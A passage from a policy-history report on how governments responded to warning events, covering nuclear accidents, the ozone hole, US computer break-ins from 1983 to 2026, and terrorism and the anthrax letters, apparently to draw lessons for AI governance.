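- The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to warn the IAEA and any state that may be affected when an accident could spread significant radiation across a border. It must also supply the time, the place and the data that others need to protect people.
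- The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency provides a way to ask for help through the IAEA. A country that receives a request only has to say promptly whether it can help.

Neither convention set safety rules for building or running reactors, or gave foreign inspectors access to them. Neither dealt with compensation, and the Soviet Union paid none to other countries. Governments did not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. The conventions addressed the Soviet silence about the accident but not the reactor's flaws, which helps to explain why governments could agree on them so fast. A Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, but it relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports at a meeting, and it has no penalties.

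Without Chernobyl, the guidelines would probably have stayed voluntary for years, since governments had only recently settled for that. Reactor operators from East and West also responded to the accident by forming the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, and it took its system of peer inspections from INPO.

### Fukushima and the German phase-out

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami over the sea defences of the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The water flooded the backup generators that powered the cooling systems, and the cores of three reactors melted. The accident received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. In 2008 the plant's owner had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, far higher than the plant could withstand. It commissioned further study instead of building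 a higher wall, and did not give the regulator the figure until four days before the tsunami.

Japan's response was substantial. The government moved safety regulation from the ministry that promoted nuclear power to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012, and it kept every reactor in the country shut for almost two years while operators tried to meet new standards. Abroad, IAEA members adopted an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety in September 2011. The plan asked countries to reassess their plants' defences against natural disasters and to invite more expert reviews, but it was not binding. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the 1994 convention that would have required countries to design new plants, and upgrade old ones, to prevent long-term contamination. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

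Writers who ask when an AI accident might lead to a treaty often compare Fukushima with Chernobyl. Most of the airborne material from Fukushima blew out over the Pacific, so neighbouring countries suffered little direct harm. Japan also had a duty to report the accident and did so, so there was no obvious gap in the law like the one Soviet secrecy had exposed. The remaining issue was the safety of the reactors themselves, and governments with large nuclear industries did not want an outside body to set binding safety standards.

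Some of the strongest reactions to reactor accidents have come from voters in other countries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the three accidents damaged the industry's reputation so badly that they fuelled successful anti-nuclear movements abroad. Swedes voted in 1980, a year after Three Mile Island, to phase out their reactors, though the country still runs several. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and the government closed the remaining plants.

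Germany went further after Fukushima. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government suspended operations at the oldest reactors, and that summer parliament set closing dates for every reactor, the last of them in 2022. The final three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the shortage of Russian gas. The accident changed less than these closures suggest, because an earlier government had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives only in late 2010. Without Fukushima, German reactors would probably have run for about another decade, unless a later government had shortened their lives again.

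The closures removed the risk of a German reactor accident but increased air pollution. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal plants had made up much of the lost electricity, and that the extra pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower air breaks them down. Molina and Rowland argued that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then gives it up to a loose oxygen atom, and can repeat this to destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so thinning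 the layer would harm people everywhere.

The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone, and Canada and some Nordic countries took similar steps. American consumers had already begun to avoid the sprays. Regulation then stalled, while refrigeration and other uses kept growing. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which promised research and cooperation but no cuts. Countries that had banned spray cans wanted others to do the same, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its producers were well below.

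Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. Existing models had not predicted such a loss. NASA's satellites had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors. NASA's maps soon showed a hole larger than the United States.

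Talks on binding cuts began in December 1986, and 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries could wait ten years. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later exporting to them. A country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and customers, and a company could not escape the limits by moving its factory there.

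DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had campaigned against controls for a decade. It had largely stopped work on substitutes around 1980, although people often explain its change of position by saying that it already had profitable ones. In 1986 it said it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation made buyers willing to pay more for them. DuPont also expected the United States to regulate again. To settle a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had agreed to decide on new rules by late 1987. A treaty would bind DuPont's European competitors as well. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of the company's revenue, which limited its financial risk.

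The Reagan administration's support was more surprising, because some of its members disliked any new regulation. Newspapers reported in 1987 that the interior secretary had suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative. Secretary of State George Shultz and the EPA's head, Lee Thomas, argued for deep cuts. The president's economic advisers unexpectedly strengthened their case by concluding that the benefits of preventing skin cancer far exceeded the costs of the cuts. Reagan sided with Shultz and Thomas, and the Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to none.

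Whether the hole persuaded the negotiators is disputed. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, said it did not. Nobody had yet proved what caused it, so the delegates agreed to leave it out of their discussions and relied on models of gradual worldwide loss. The timing supports him, because scientists announced the decisive evidence, from aircraft that flew into the hole, two weeks after the signing. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued that the hole still changed the mood of the talks and made precaution easier to defend. Governments accepted in 1987 the kind of limits they had refused in early 1985. But the lawsuit, DuPont's change of position and a major new scientific assessment came in the same two and a half years, and no one can separate their effects from the hole's. Even without the hole, the EPA would probably have imposed some limits, and a weaker treaty might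 well have followed.

The hole more clearly influenced what came next. In March 1988 a panel of scientists blamed it on CFCs and reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making the chemicals. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end production by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China and India, which had stayed out, then joined. In Copenhagen in 1992, governments moved the deadline for industrial countries from 2000 to 1996. The 1987 treaty had made this easier by requiring regular scientific reviews and allowing members to tighten existing limits without a new round of ratification.

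Every country in the world has now joined the protocol, and together they have eliminated about 99 per cent of the production and use of the substances it controls. In 2016 a team led by the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon found that the September hole had shrunk by about 4 million square kilometres since 2000. In 2022 the treaty's scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery takes this long because CFCs last for decades in the air. Compliance has slipped at least once. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down.

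### How the four warnings score

The judgements about attention in the table rest on inquiries, referendums and treaty talks that were still going on a year later.

| Warning | Attention for a year | New money | Binding law | Lasting body | Risk fell | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | $11 million a year from utilities; government money unclear | Yes, NRC rules | INPO, which is private | Probably | Restraint |
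| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Unclear | Yes, two conventions | The operators' association, which is private | Partly | Restraint |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes in Japan | In Japan and Germany, but no treaty | Yes, Japan's regulator | Unclear | Restraint |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Yes, the fund agreed in 1990 | Yes | Yes, the fund and the treaty's secretariat | Yes | Restraint |

Serious reactor accidents are so rare that the effect of reforms on risk is hard to measure. After the mid-1980s, American plants had fewer emergency shutdowns and safety system failures, and their workers received less radiation. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear incidents around the world, found fewer accidents of moderate size after Three Mile Island and fewer accidents overall after Chernobyl. It also found that the reforms following those two accidents had not removed the small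 chance of an extremely costly accident.

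## Computer break-ins, 1983 to 2026

Officials who protect computer networks have had decades of steady break-ins to learn from, while nuclear regulators have had only a handful of serious reactor accidents. In the United States, these break-ins have led to directives, emergency teams, a military command and a great deal of spending, but seldom to rules that private companies must obey. Congress passed the broadest such law in 2022, and companies still had no duties under it in November 2026.

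### WarGames and the Reagan directive

In April 1967 Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation think tank, wrote a paper about a risk in the Defense Department's plan to link computers through the ARPAnet, a forerunner of the internet. He argued that once people could reach a machine from unprotected places, anyone with the right skills could get in and take secret files, but few officials paid attention.

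The film *WarGames*, in which a teenager unknowingly breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, opened on 3 June 1983. President Reagan watched it the next night. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) recounts that a few days later Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether something like the film's plot could really happen. The general replied a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". Ware had assured the screenwriters that their plot was plausible.

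In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). It gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the leading role in protecting government computers that handled sensitive information. Kaplan writes that the NSA's new responsibilities also covered business and personal computers, but the directive's text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), directs officials only to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies.

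Even so, many in Congress did not want an eavesdropping agency overseeing civilian computers. Representative Jack Brooks sponsored the Computer Security Act of 1987, which put the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in charge of standards for unclassified civilian systems.

The film probably made the directive come sooner, but the NSA had its own reasons to want one. An NSA official later wrote in a memorandum that the agency had "engineered" NSDD-145 (in *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a collection by the privacy group EPIC). The directive also built on a narrower 1977 order about protecting communications, and the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) shows that officials had a draft within three months of the film's release. Reagan's question gave the NSA an opening for its proposal,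 much as the thalidomide disaster had given Senator Kefauver one.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the internet. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) reports that within hours it reached up to 6,000 of the network's about 60,000 machines and disrupted most of the country's major research centres. University experts removed it from most sites in two days. It did no permanent damage, but the auditors judged that a few changes could have made it very destructive.

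The network had no emergency service. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three miles away. Two scientists at the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, coordinated the repairs and wrote a memo proposing a permanent team. On 14 November, 12 days after the worm appeared, the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) opened in a government-funded institute at Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA could act quickly because it needed no new law and the institute already existed.

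The CERT model spread widely. An international association of such teams, founded in 1990, grew to include 313 teams in 68 countries, and the Department of Homeland Security modeled its own team on CERT in 2003. CERT could warn people and help them make repairs, but it could not require anyone to install the fixes.

In June 1989 GAO called for a stronger response. It reported that no organisation was responsible for the security of the internet as a whole, and recommended an interagency group to set policy for it. Each university or agency looked after its own machines, and a DARPA official credited this arrangement with letting the network grow. No authority with power over the whole internet emerged, and by the mid-1990s private companies were running most of the network. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the early internet as an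 example of how initial choices about design and governance constrain later ones.

### Eligible Receiver

By the mid-1990s military technicians were detecting frequent break-ins to Defense Department networks, but few senior officers cared, according to Slate's *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (2016). Kenneth Minihan, who had commanded some of these technicians before becoming director of the NSA, arranged a demonstration. In June 1997, in an exercise named Eligible Receiver, a few dozen NSA staff played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. They used only publicly available equipment and software, and most of the defenders did not know it was an exercise.

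The attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines were simulated, but the team really did break into the Pentagon's networks. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) quotes a team member as saying that they used only about 30 per cent of what they could have. The agency that ran the networks needed months to restore them fully, according to *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (Sobczak, 2015).

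The following February, the Pentagon found real intruders in its systems while American forces were preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. Officials first suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two Californian teenagers and an Israeli who had coached them. According to a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing, the episode confirmed the exercise's findings, including the lack of an effective warning system.

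The clearest result was the joint task force that the Defense Department set up in December 1998 to defend its networks. After several reorganisations, it became part of US Cyber Command, founded in 2010. For civilian systems, President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 in May 1998. It listed 12 areas critical to the country, such as banking, water and electric power, and gave each one a lead agency. It aimed to protect them all by 2003, but the Congressional Research Service (2001) describes its approach to the private sector as a "dialogue". Clinton would probably have issued the directive without the exercise, because a commission he had appointed in 1996 was already studying the subject.

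In February 2003 GAO still reported computer security weaknesses at 24 major federal agencies. Herb Lin, a Stanford researcher, told Sobczak that the exercise had set off a "flurry of activity" before the military turned to other priorities, including two wars. He thought the importance given to computer security had since risen and fallen with the latest news.

### The theft of personnel records

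In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on federal employees, disclosed that intruders had stolen the records of 4.2 million people. A month later it said they had also taken material from background checks on 21.5 million people. Applicants for security clearances had listed their relatives, debts and drug use on the background-check forms, information that could help a foreign intelligence service recruit or blackmail them. American officials blamed China. The office's inspector general had reported weaknesses for years, and in late 2014 had advised it to consider shutting down systems that lacked a valid security approval.

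The director of the office resigned, and the White House gave agencies 30 days to fix their most serious weaknesses. A new bureau took over background checks in 2016, and the Defense Department now does its work. In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Act, which required agencies to adopt specific protections and shielded companies from lawsuits for voluntarily sharing information about attacks. Privacy objections had blocked similar information-sharing bills for several years, and the theft helped this one pass. But information from companies would have done little to prevent the theft, which resulted from neglect inside a government office.

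The theft led to little retaliation, partly because it was ordinary espionage on a large scale. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said publicly that the United States would have done the same given the chance.

### SolarWinds

In December 2020 the security company FireEye found spies in its network and traced the break-in to a product from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software helps organisations manage their networks. The spies had tampered with an update that about 18,000 customers installed. They then went further into the systems of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, including the Treasury and the Justice Department. The United States later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

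The spies had been inside some of these networks for most of the year. A federal detection system that had cost billions of dollars missed them. The government learned of the breach only because FireEye chose to report it, though no law required the company to.

In March 2021 Congress gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for network defence, an extra $650 million, and added $1 billion to a fund for replacing old government computer systems. In April President Biden imposed sanctions on Russian organisations and expelled ten diplomats. His officials were also drafting Executive Order 14028, which he signed on 12 May. Its main provisions were these:

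- Agencies had to encrypt their data and require more than a password to log in, and had to plan for a design in which no user or device is trusted merely for being inside the network.
- Technology contractors had to share information about break-ins that affected the government.
- Companies that sold software to the government had to meet new security standards, which officials hoped would improve the products that everyone else bought.
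- A new Cyber Safety Review Board would investigate major incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aircraft accidents.

An executive order can direct agencies and set terms for their suppliers, but it cannot impose general duties on private companies. The order also required the review board to begin with SolarWinds. The board studied other incidents instead and never published an inquiry into it. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members during another investigation.

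### Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021, five days before Biden signed the order, criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the East Coast, and demanded a ransom. They had reached the company's business systems but, as far as investigators could tell, not the equipment that moved the fuel. Colonial shut the pipeline down itself as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The Justice Department later recovered roughly half of it.

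The shutdown lasted about five days. Drivers in the south-eastern states queued for petrol and hoarded it, thousands of filling stations ran out, and the average national price passed $3 a gallon for the first time since 2014. Officials had announced in February that the executive order was coming, although reporters later tied it to the queues. The crisis drew more attention to the order and may have sped up the signing by days or weeks.

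The Colonial attack had a much greater effect on pipeline rules. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been responsible for pipeline security since 2001. It relied on voluntary guidelines, and in 2014 its pipeline branch had only one full-time position. Colonial had put off a voluntary TSA review of its computer security. But Congress had given TSA the power to issue emergency directives without the usual public consultation, and TSA used that power within three weeks of the attack.

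The first directive, in late May, required operators of the most critical pipelines to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a coordinator officials could reach at any time, and compare their practices with the guidelines. In July a second directive ordered specific protections and a recovery plan. Operators complained that TSA had copied rules for office computers that did not suit industrial equipment, and in 2022 the agency rewrote the directive to require outcomes instead of specific methods. The directives expire after a year unless TSA renews them, and it did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024. Without the queues, TSA would probably have kept its voluntary approach for some years.

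### The law on reporting incidents

SolarWinds and Colonial both showed that the government depended on companies' willingness to report attacks. Colonial contacted the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which told CISA. A commission set up by Congress had recommended compulsory reporting in March 2020, before either incident became public. Congress dropped a reporting measure from the annual defence bill in December 2021, then passed it in March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised fears of attacks on American infrastructure.

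The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) requires companies in 16 sectors to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Congress left CISA to define by rule which companies and incidents the law covers, and the reporting duties begin only when that rule takes effect. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) explain in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that regulators cannot use the contents of a report as grounds for enforcement.

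CISA published a proposal in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Industry groups sent hundreds of comments. They asked CISA to drop company size as a reason for inclusion and warned that a low threshold would overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. Many already reported incidents to other regulators and wanted one report to satisfy them all. Some worried that a central store of their unrepaired weaknesses would attract spies. The objections are reasonable, but settling them has taken longer than writing the law did.

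The final rule was due in autumn 2025. That August, the government moved the date to May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). A lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding then pushed public meetings from March to June, and CISA missed a new September target. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the rule was still under review on 11 November, more than four and a half years after the law passed. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for the rule to take effect.

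### Why Ukraine's blackouts changed less

On 23 December 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine for several hours. They also disabled some of the power companies' equipment, so staff had to run parts of the grid by hand for weeks. A year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. American officials attributed both attacks to Russia. Unlike Colonial Pipeline's attackers, those in Ukraine deliberately switched off a public service and damaged the systems that ran it.

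The US government responded to the attacks on Ukraine mostly with technical measures. A team of American specialists visited Ukraine, and the government sent warnings and advice to electricity companies in the United States. The Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020. The government took no action comparable to the pipeline directives.

The most obvious reason is that the victims were Ukrainians, who lost power for a few hours in a country already at war with Russian-backed forces. Millions of American voters felt the effects of Colonial's shutdown or saw them on the local news. But American electricity companies had also been under compulsory computer security standards since 2008, following a law that Congress passed after the 2003 blackout, so a new rule would have added less for them than for pipelines, which had no such standards. The comparison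 therefore supports the view that everyday disruption moves governments more than technical seriousness does, but it cannot show how much more.

### Federal spending

No single series tracks federal computer security spending over the whole period, because officials kept changing what they counted. President Clinton asked for about $1.5 billion for computer security and infrastructure protection in fiscal 2000. By fiscal 2016 the government was spending about $14 billion on computer security. After the personnel records theft, President Obama asked for $19 billion for fiscal 2017, but Congress did not provide all of it. For fiscal 2025 President Biden requested about $13 billion for civilian agencies and $14.5 billion for the Defense Department. The Defense Department money also pays for attacks on other countries' networks.

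Most of this growth looks gradual, and much of it would have happened anyway as the government moved its work onto computers. The effect of SolarWinds is easier to see in CISA's annual budget, which rose from about $2.0 billion in 2021 to $2.9 billion in 2023. The agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025, when the Trump administration cut the federal workforce.

### Habituation or private ownership

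One explanation for the weak record on binding rules is habituation. Break-ins resemble one another and most cause no deaths, so people come to regard stolen data as a nuisance of modern life. A warning needs to surprise people, and after 40 years of headlines a break-in rarely does. Even the intrusions by AI agents in 2026 and the attack on Britain's benefits department joined a long line of similar news. Official findings have also been repetitive, which supports this account. In 1989 GAO complained that nobody was in charge of internet security, and in 1997 the Pentagon's exercise found confusion about who was responsible for responding to an attack.

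Habituation alone should have made responses weaker over time, but the first compulsory cybersecurity rules for pipelines came in 2021, after decades of smaller incidents. Habituation may instead raise the amount of disruption needed to get a response, and fuel queues across several states may have been enough.

The other explanation is that the government does not own most of the systems at risk. According to the Defense Department's 2015 strategy, which Sobczak quotes, the private sector owned over 90 per cent of cyberspace's networks and infrastructure. Officials could reorganise the Pentagon's own defences by order, but from NSDD-145 onwards they could only encourage companies. When senators tried to set security standards for critical infrastructure in 2012, the US Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, which failed even after its sponsors made the standards voluntary.

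Government action seems to depend more on whether an agency already has legal power over the owners than on whether the owners are private. TSA had that power over pipelines and acted in three weeks, while CISA needed a new statute for everyone else and had no rule in force after four years. Private ownership alone cannot be a sufficient explanation, because Congress regulated privately owned steamboats, drug companies and airlines, and the stolen personnel records were in a government system that officials had neglected for years. Habituation probably helps explain why Congress has felt so little pressure to grant agencies such powers. Private ownership makes habituation worse, because companies that need not report break-ins usually keep them quiet, and the public sees only some of the damage.

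### Results on the five tests

Most of these responses were defensive, so they neither restrained nor accelerated computing. The exception is Cyber Command, which also attacks foreign networks. The entries on attention are based on hearings, official reports and later orders.

| Warning | Attention for a year | New money | Binding law | Lasting body | Risk fell | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
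| WarGames, 1983 | Yes, among officials | Unclear | For federal agencies only | Yes, a committee on national security systems | No | Defence |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Yes, among specialists | A little | No | Yes, CERT | No | Defence |
| Eligible Receiver, 1997 | Yes, then it faded | Some | No | Yes, now part of Cyber Command | No | Defence, and later acceleration |
| Personnel records, 2015 | Yes | Some | For federal agencies only | Yes, for background checks | Unclear | Defence |
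| SolarWinds, 2020 | Yes | Yes | For agencies and their suppliers | No, the review board lost its members | Unclear | Defence |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Yes | Unclear | Yes for pipelines; CIRCIA not yet in force | No new one | Unclear | Defence |

The entries on risk are the weakest because nobody has a reliable count of break-ins. The internet crime losses that Americans reported to the Federal Bureau of Investigation rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024, but much of the loss came from fraud that involved no break-in, and some of the rise may reflect fuller reporting. CIRCIA would give the government its first compulsory count of serious incidents across critical infrastructure, so the delay in its rule also delays any good measure of whether the other responses worked.

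## Terrorism, anthrax and the Iraq weapons estimate, 1993 to 2004

For most of the 1990s American officials responded only modestly to terrorism, as they did to computer break-ins. Al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist network, had killed fewer than 50 Americans before 11 September 2001, when its members crashed four hijacked airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The US government had received several warnings of such an attack and done little about them. Afterwards it responded on an enormous scale, and also acted on a warning about Iraq that turned out to be wrong.

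### Three warnings

On 26 February 1993 a truck bomb exploded in the garage under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people and injuring more than a thousand. Ramzi Yousef, who planted it, later said he had hoped to kill 250,000. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) made its first arrest within a week, when one of the plotters went back to the rental office for his $400 deposit on the truck. Prosecutors eventually convicted Yousef and several others.

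The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the official inquiry's 2004 report, argues that this success had a drawback. A trial establishes the defendants' guilt and then closes the matter, and nobody involved was responsible for asking whether worse might follow. Prosecutors had evidence of a training camp near the Afghan border, but the public remembered the man who wanted his deposit back. The bombing did real harm but fell short of Yousef's aim, and like many near misses it reassured people. The FBI's counterterrorism budget tripled in the mid-1990s and then stayed roughly level from 1998 to 2001. In 2000 the bureau still had twice as many agents working on drugs as on counterterrorism.

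A second warning came from a commission on national security led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. In January 2001 its members wrote that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years, and that the country had "no coherent or integrated governmental structures" to deal with it (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Alarms Unheeded*). *Road Map for National Security* (U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century, 2001) proposed a National Homeland Security Agency. A U.S. Senate subcommittee considered the findings at its third hearing on terrorism and homeland defence in a year, and a member of the House introduced a bill to create the agency. But in May President Bush asked Vice President Cheney to lead a separate review of national preparedness, which was only getting started in September.

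The third warning went to Bush himself. During the spring and summer of 2001 the intelligence agencies picked up many reports of planned attacks, and Bush asked his briefers several times whether any of them pointed to the United States. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) answered in his daily brief of 6 August, headed "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US", which CBS News' *Text Of The August 6, 2001 Memo* reproduces. The brief reported that Bin Laden had wanted to attack inside the country since 1997 and mentioned activity that might be preparation for hijackings, but it gave no date, target or method. It also cited about 70 FBI investigations related to Bin Laden, which Bush later said he had found heartening. The CIA had repeated the FBI's figure, and no one checked what the investigations involved.

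### The 9/11 Commission's explanation

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* blames failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. But officials had imagined hijackers using an airliner as a weapon. Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered the idea in August 1999 and judged it unlikely, because a suicide hijacking would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from preparing for a war in Korea.

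Nobody worked out what such a plot would require. The commissioners believed that analysts who tried would soon have seen that terrorists needed a suicidal pilot, and would then have watched for suspicious students at flight schools. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Arizona reported his suspicions about flight students, and in August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an extremist who was learning to fly large jets. The director of the CIA heard about Moussaoui within weeks, but the FBI's acting director did not hear until 11 September.

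On policy, the commissioners found that neither President Clinton nor President Bush had settled how dangerous al-Qaeda was. They wrote that "it is hardest to mount a major effort while a problem still seems minor". The last national intelligence estimate on terrorism before the attacks came out in 1997 and mentioned Bin Laden in only three sentences. Richard Clarke, the White House official in charge of counterterrorism, asked in January 2001 for a decision on whether al-Qaeda was "a first order threat". He asked again on 4 September, a week before the attacks, but wrote of hundreds of deaths, not thousands.

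The 9/11 Commission knew how easy it is to find warnings after a disaster. It quoted Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of Pearl Harbor, who wrote that a signal is always clear after the event. Clarke told the commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one theory among tens of thousands of threat reports, and admitted that his own advice would not have stopped the attack even if Bush had taken it at once. The federal judge Richard Posner went further in a 2005 book. Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, summarises Posner's view that the United States had probably already reached the limit of what it could do to prevent serious surprise attacks.

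The political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) disagreed, pointing out that the director of the CIA had publicly ranked terrorism among the top threats to the country every year from 1994 to 2001, and that earlier reviews had found the same weaknesses in the intelligence agencies as the commission did. This is good evidence that officials knew of a general danger, but it does not show that they could have found this particular plot. The hindsight objection is weaker for defences that did not depend on finding the plot. Stronger cockpit doors, one of the measures the commissioners thought any serious review would have suggested, would have made all four hijackings harder. Airlines would probably have complained about the cost, and before September 2001 they might well have blocked the requirement.

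### New powers, a department and an intelligence director

Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks. It widened the government's power to tap phones, search records and trace money, and made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information. Congress had refused the Clinton administration some similar powers in 1996. The new sharing rules addressed only part of the problem. The 9/11 Commission found that officials had sometimes withheld information because they misunderstood the old law or because nobody had asked for it.

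In November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration, which put federal employees in charge of screening passengers. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs had already considered the Hart–Rudman proposal on 21 September, in *Responding to Homeland Threats* (2001), a hearing on whether the government was organised to meet such attacks. The committee's chairman, Joseph Lieberman, introduced a bill for a new department in October. Bush at first preferred a small White House office but backed a department in June 2002. He signed the Homeland Security Act on 25 November 2002, and on 1 March 2003 most of the 22 agencies it merged, with about 180,000 staff, moved into the Department of Homeland Security. Congress would probably not have passed such a law without the attacks, because it took agencies from other departments and authority from dozens of committees. Because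 Hart and Rudman had already written the proposal, its supporters were ready when the political opportunity came.

The last major law followed the 9/11 Commission's report of 22 July 2004. The commissioners wanted a national intelligence director who would control the agencies' budgets and could hire and fire their leaders (The Washington Times, 2004). Victims' families lobbied for the plan during an election campaign, and Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act on 17 December. The Act created the director, but with less power over money and staff than the commissioners wanted. Posner thought Congress had acted too hastily and that the benefits of centralising intelligence were exaggerated, according to his publisher, the Hoover Institution. The idea of a director separate from the CIA was decades old, so the law was another case of an event reviving a shelved proposal.

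### From the Tokyo subway to Dark Winter

On 20 March 1995 members of a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. In 1993 members had also sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building, but nobody fell ill because they had used a harmless strain meant for animal vaccines. The police learned of the 1993 attack only after the subway attack.

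Japan banned the possession of sarin within weeks. In the United States, Senator Sam Nunn held hearings on the cult that autumn, and with Senators Richard Lugar and Pete Domenici he sponsored the Defense Against Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of September 1996. The act paid to train police, fire and medical crews in 120 cities. Another 1996 law ordered the first controls on shipments of dangerous pathogens, after an Ohio man with links to white supremacists bought plague bacteria by post. The Oklahoma City truck bomb, which killed 168 people a month after the subway attack, also contributed to these laws, and no one can say how much Congress would have done about terrorism if only one of the two attacks had occurred.

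Five years later, biological terrorism was still mainly a subject for specialists. On 22 and 23 June 2001, four research organisations ran an exercise called Dark Winter, which simulated a smallpox attack on three American states. Nunn played the president, and other former officials played members of the National Security Council. The country had about 12 million usable vaccine doses, and the players soon ran short. After two simulated weeks, 16,000 people in 25 states had smallpox and 1,000 had died. Critics later objected that the designers had assumed each patient would infect ten others, well above most historical estimates.

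The direct effect of the Dark Winter exercise is hard to find. The government had already ordered 40 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine in 2000. It ordered enough for the whole population in November 2001, after anthrax had killed people, although the exercise had vividly shown officials what a shortage would mean.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to media offices and two senators in at least four letters. Doctors identified 22 cases between 4 October and 20 November, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). Eleven of the victims had inhaled the spores, and five of those 11 died. Workers took three months to decontaminate a Senate office building.

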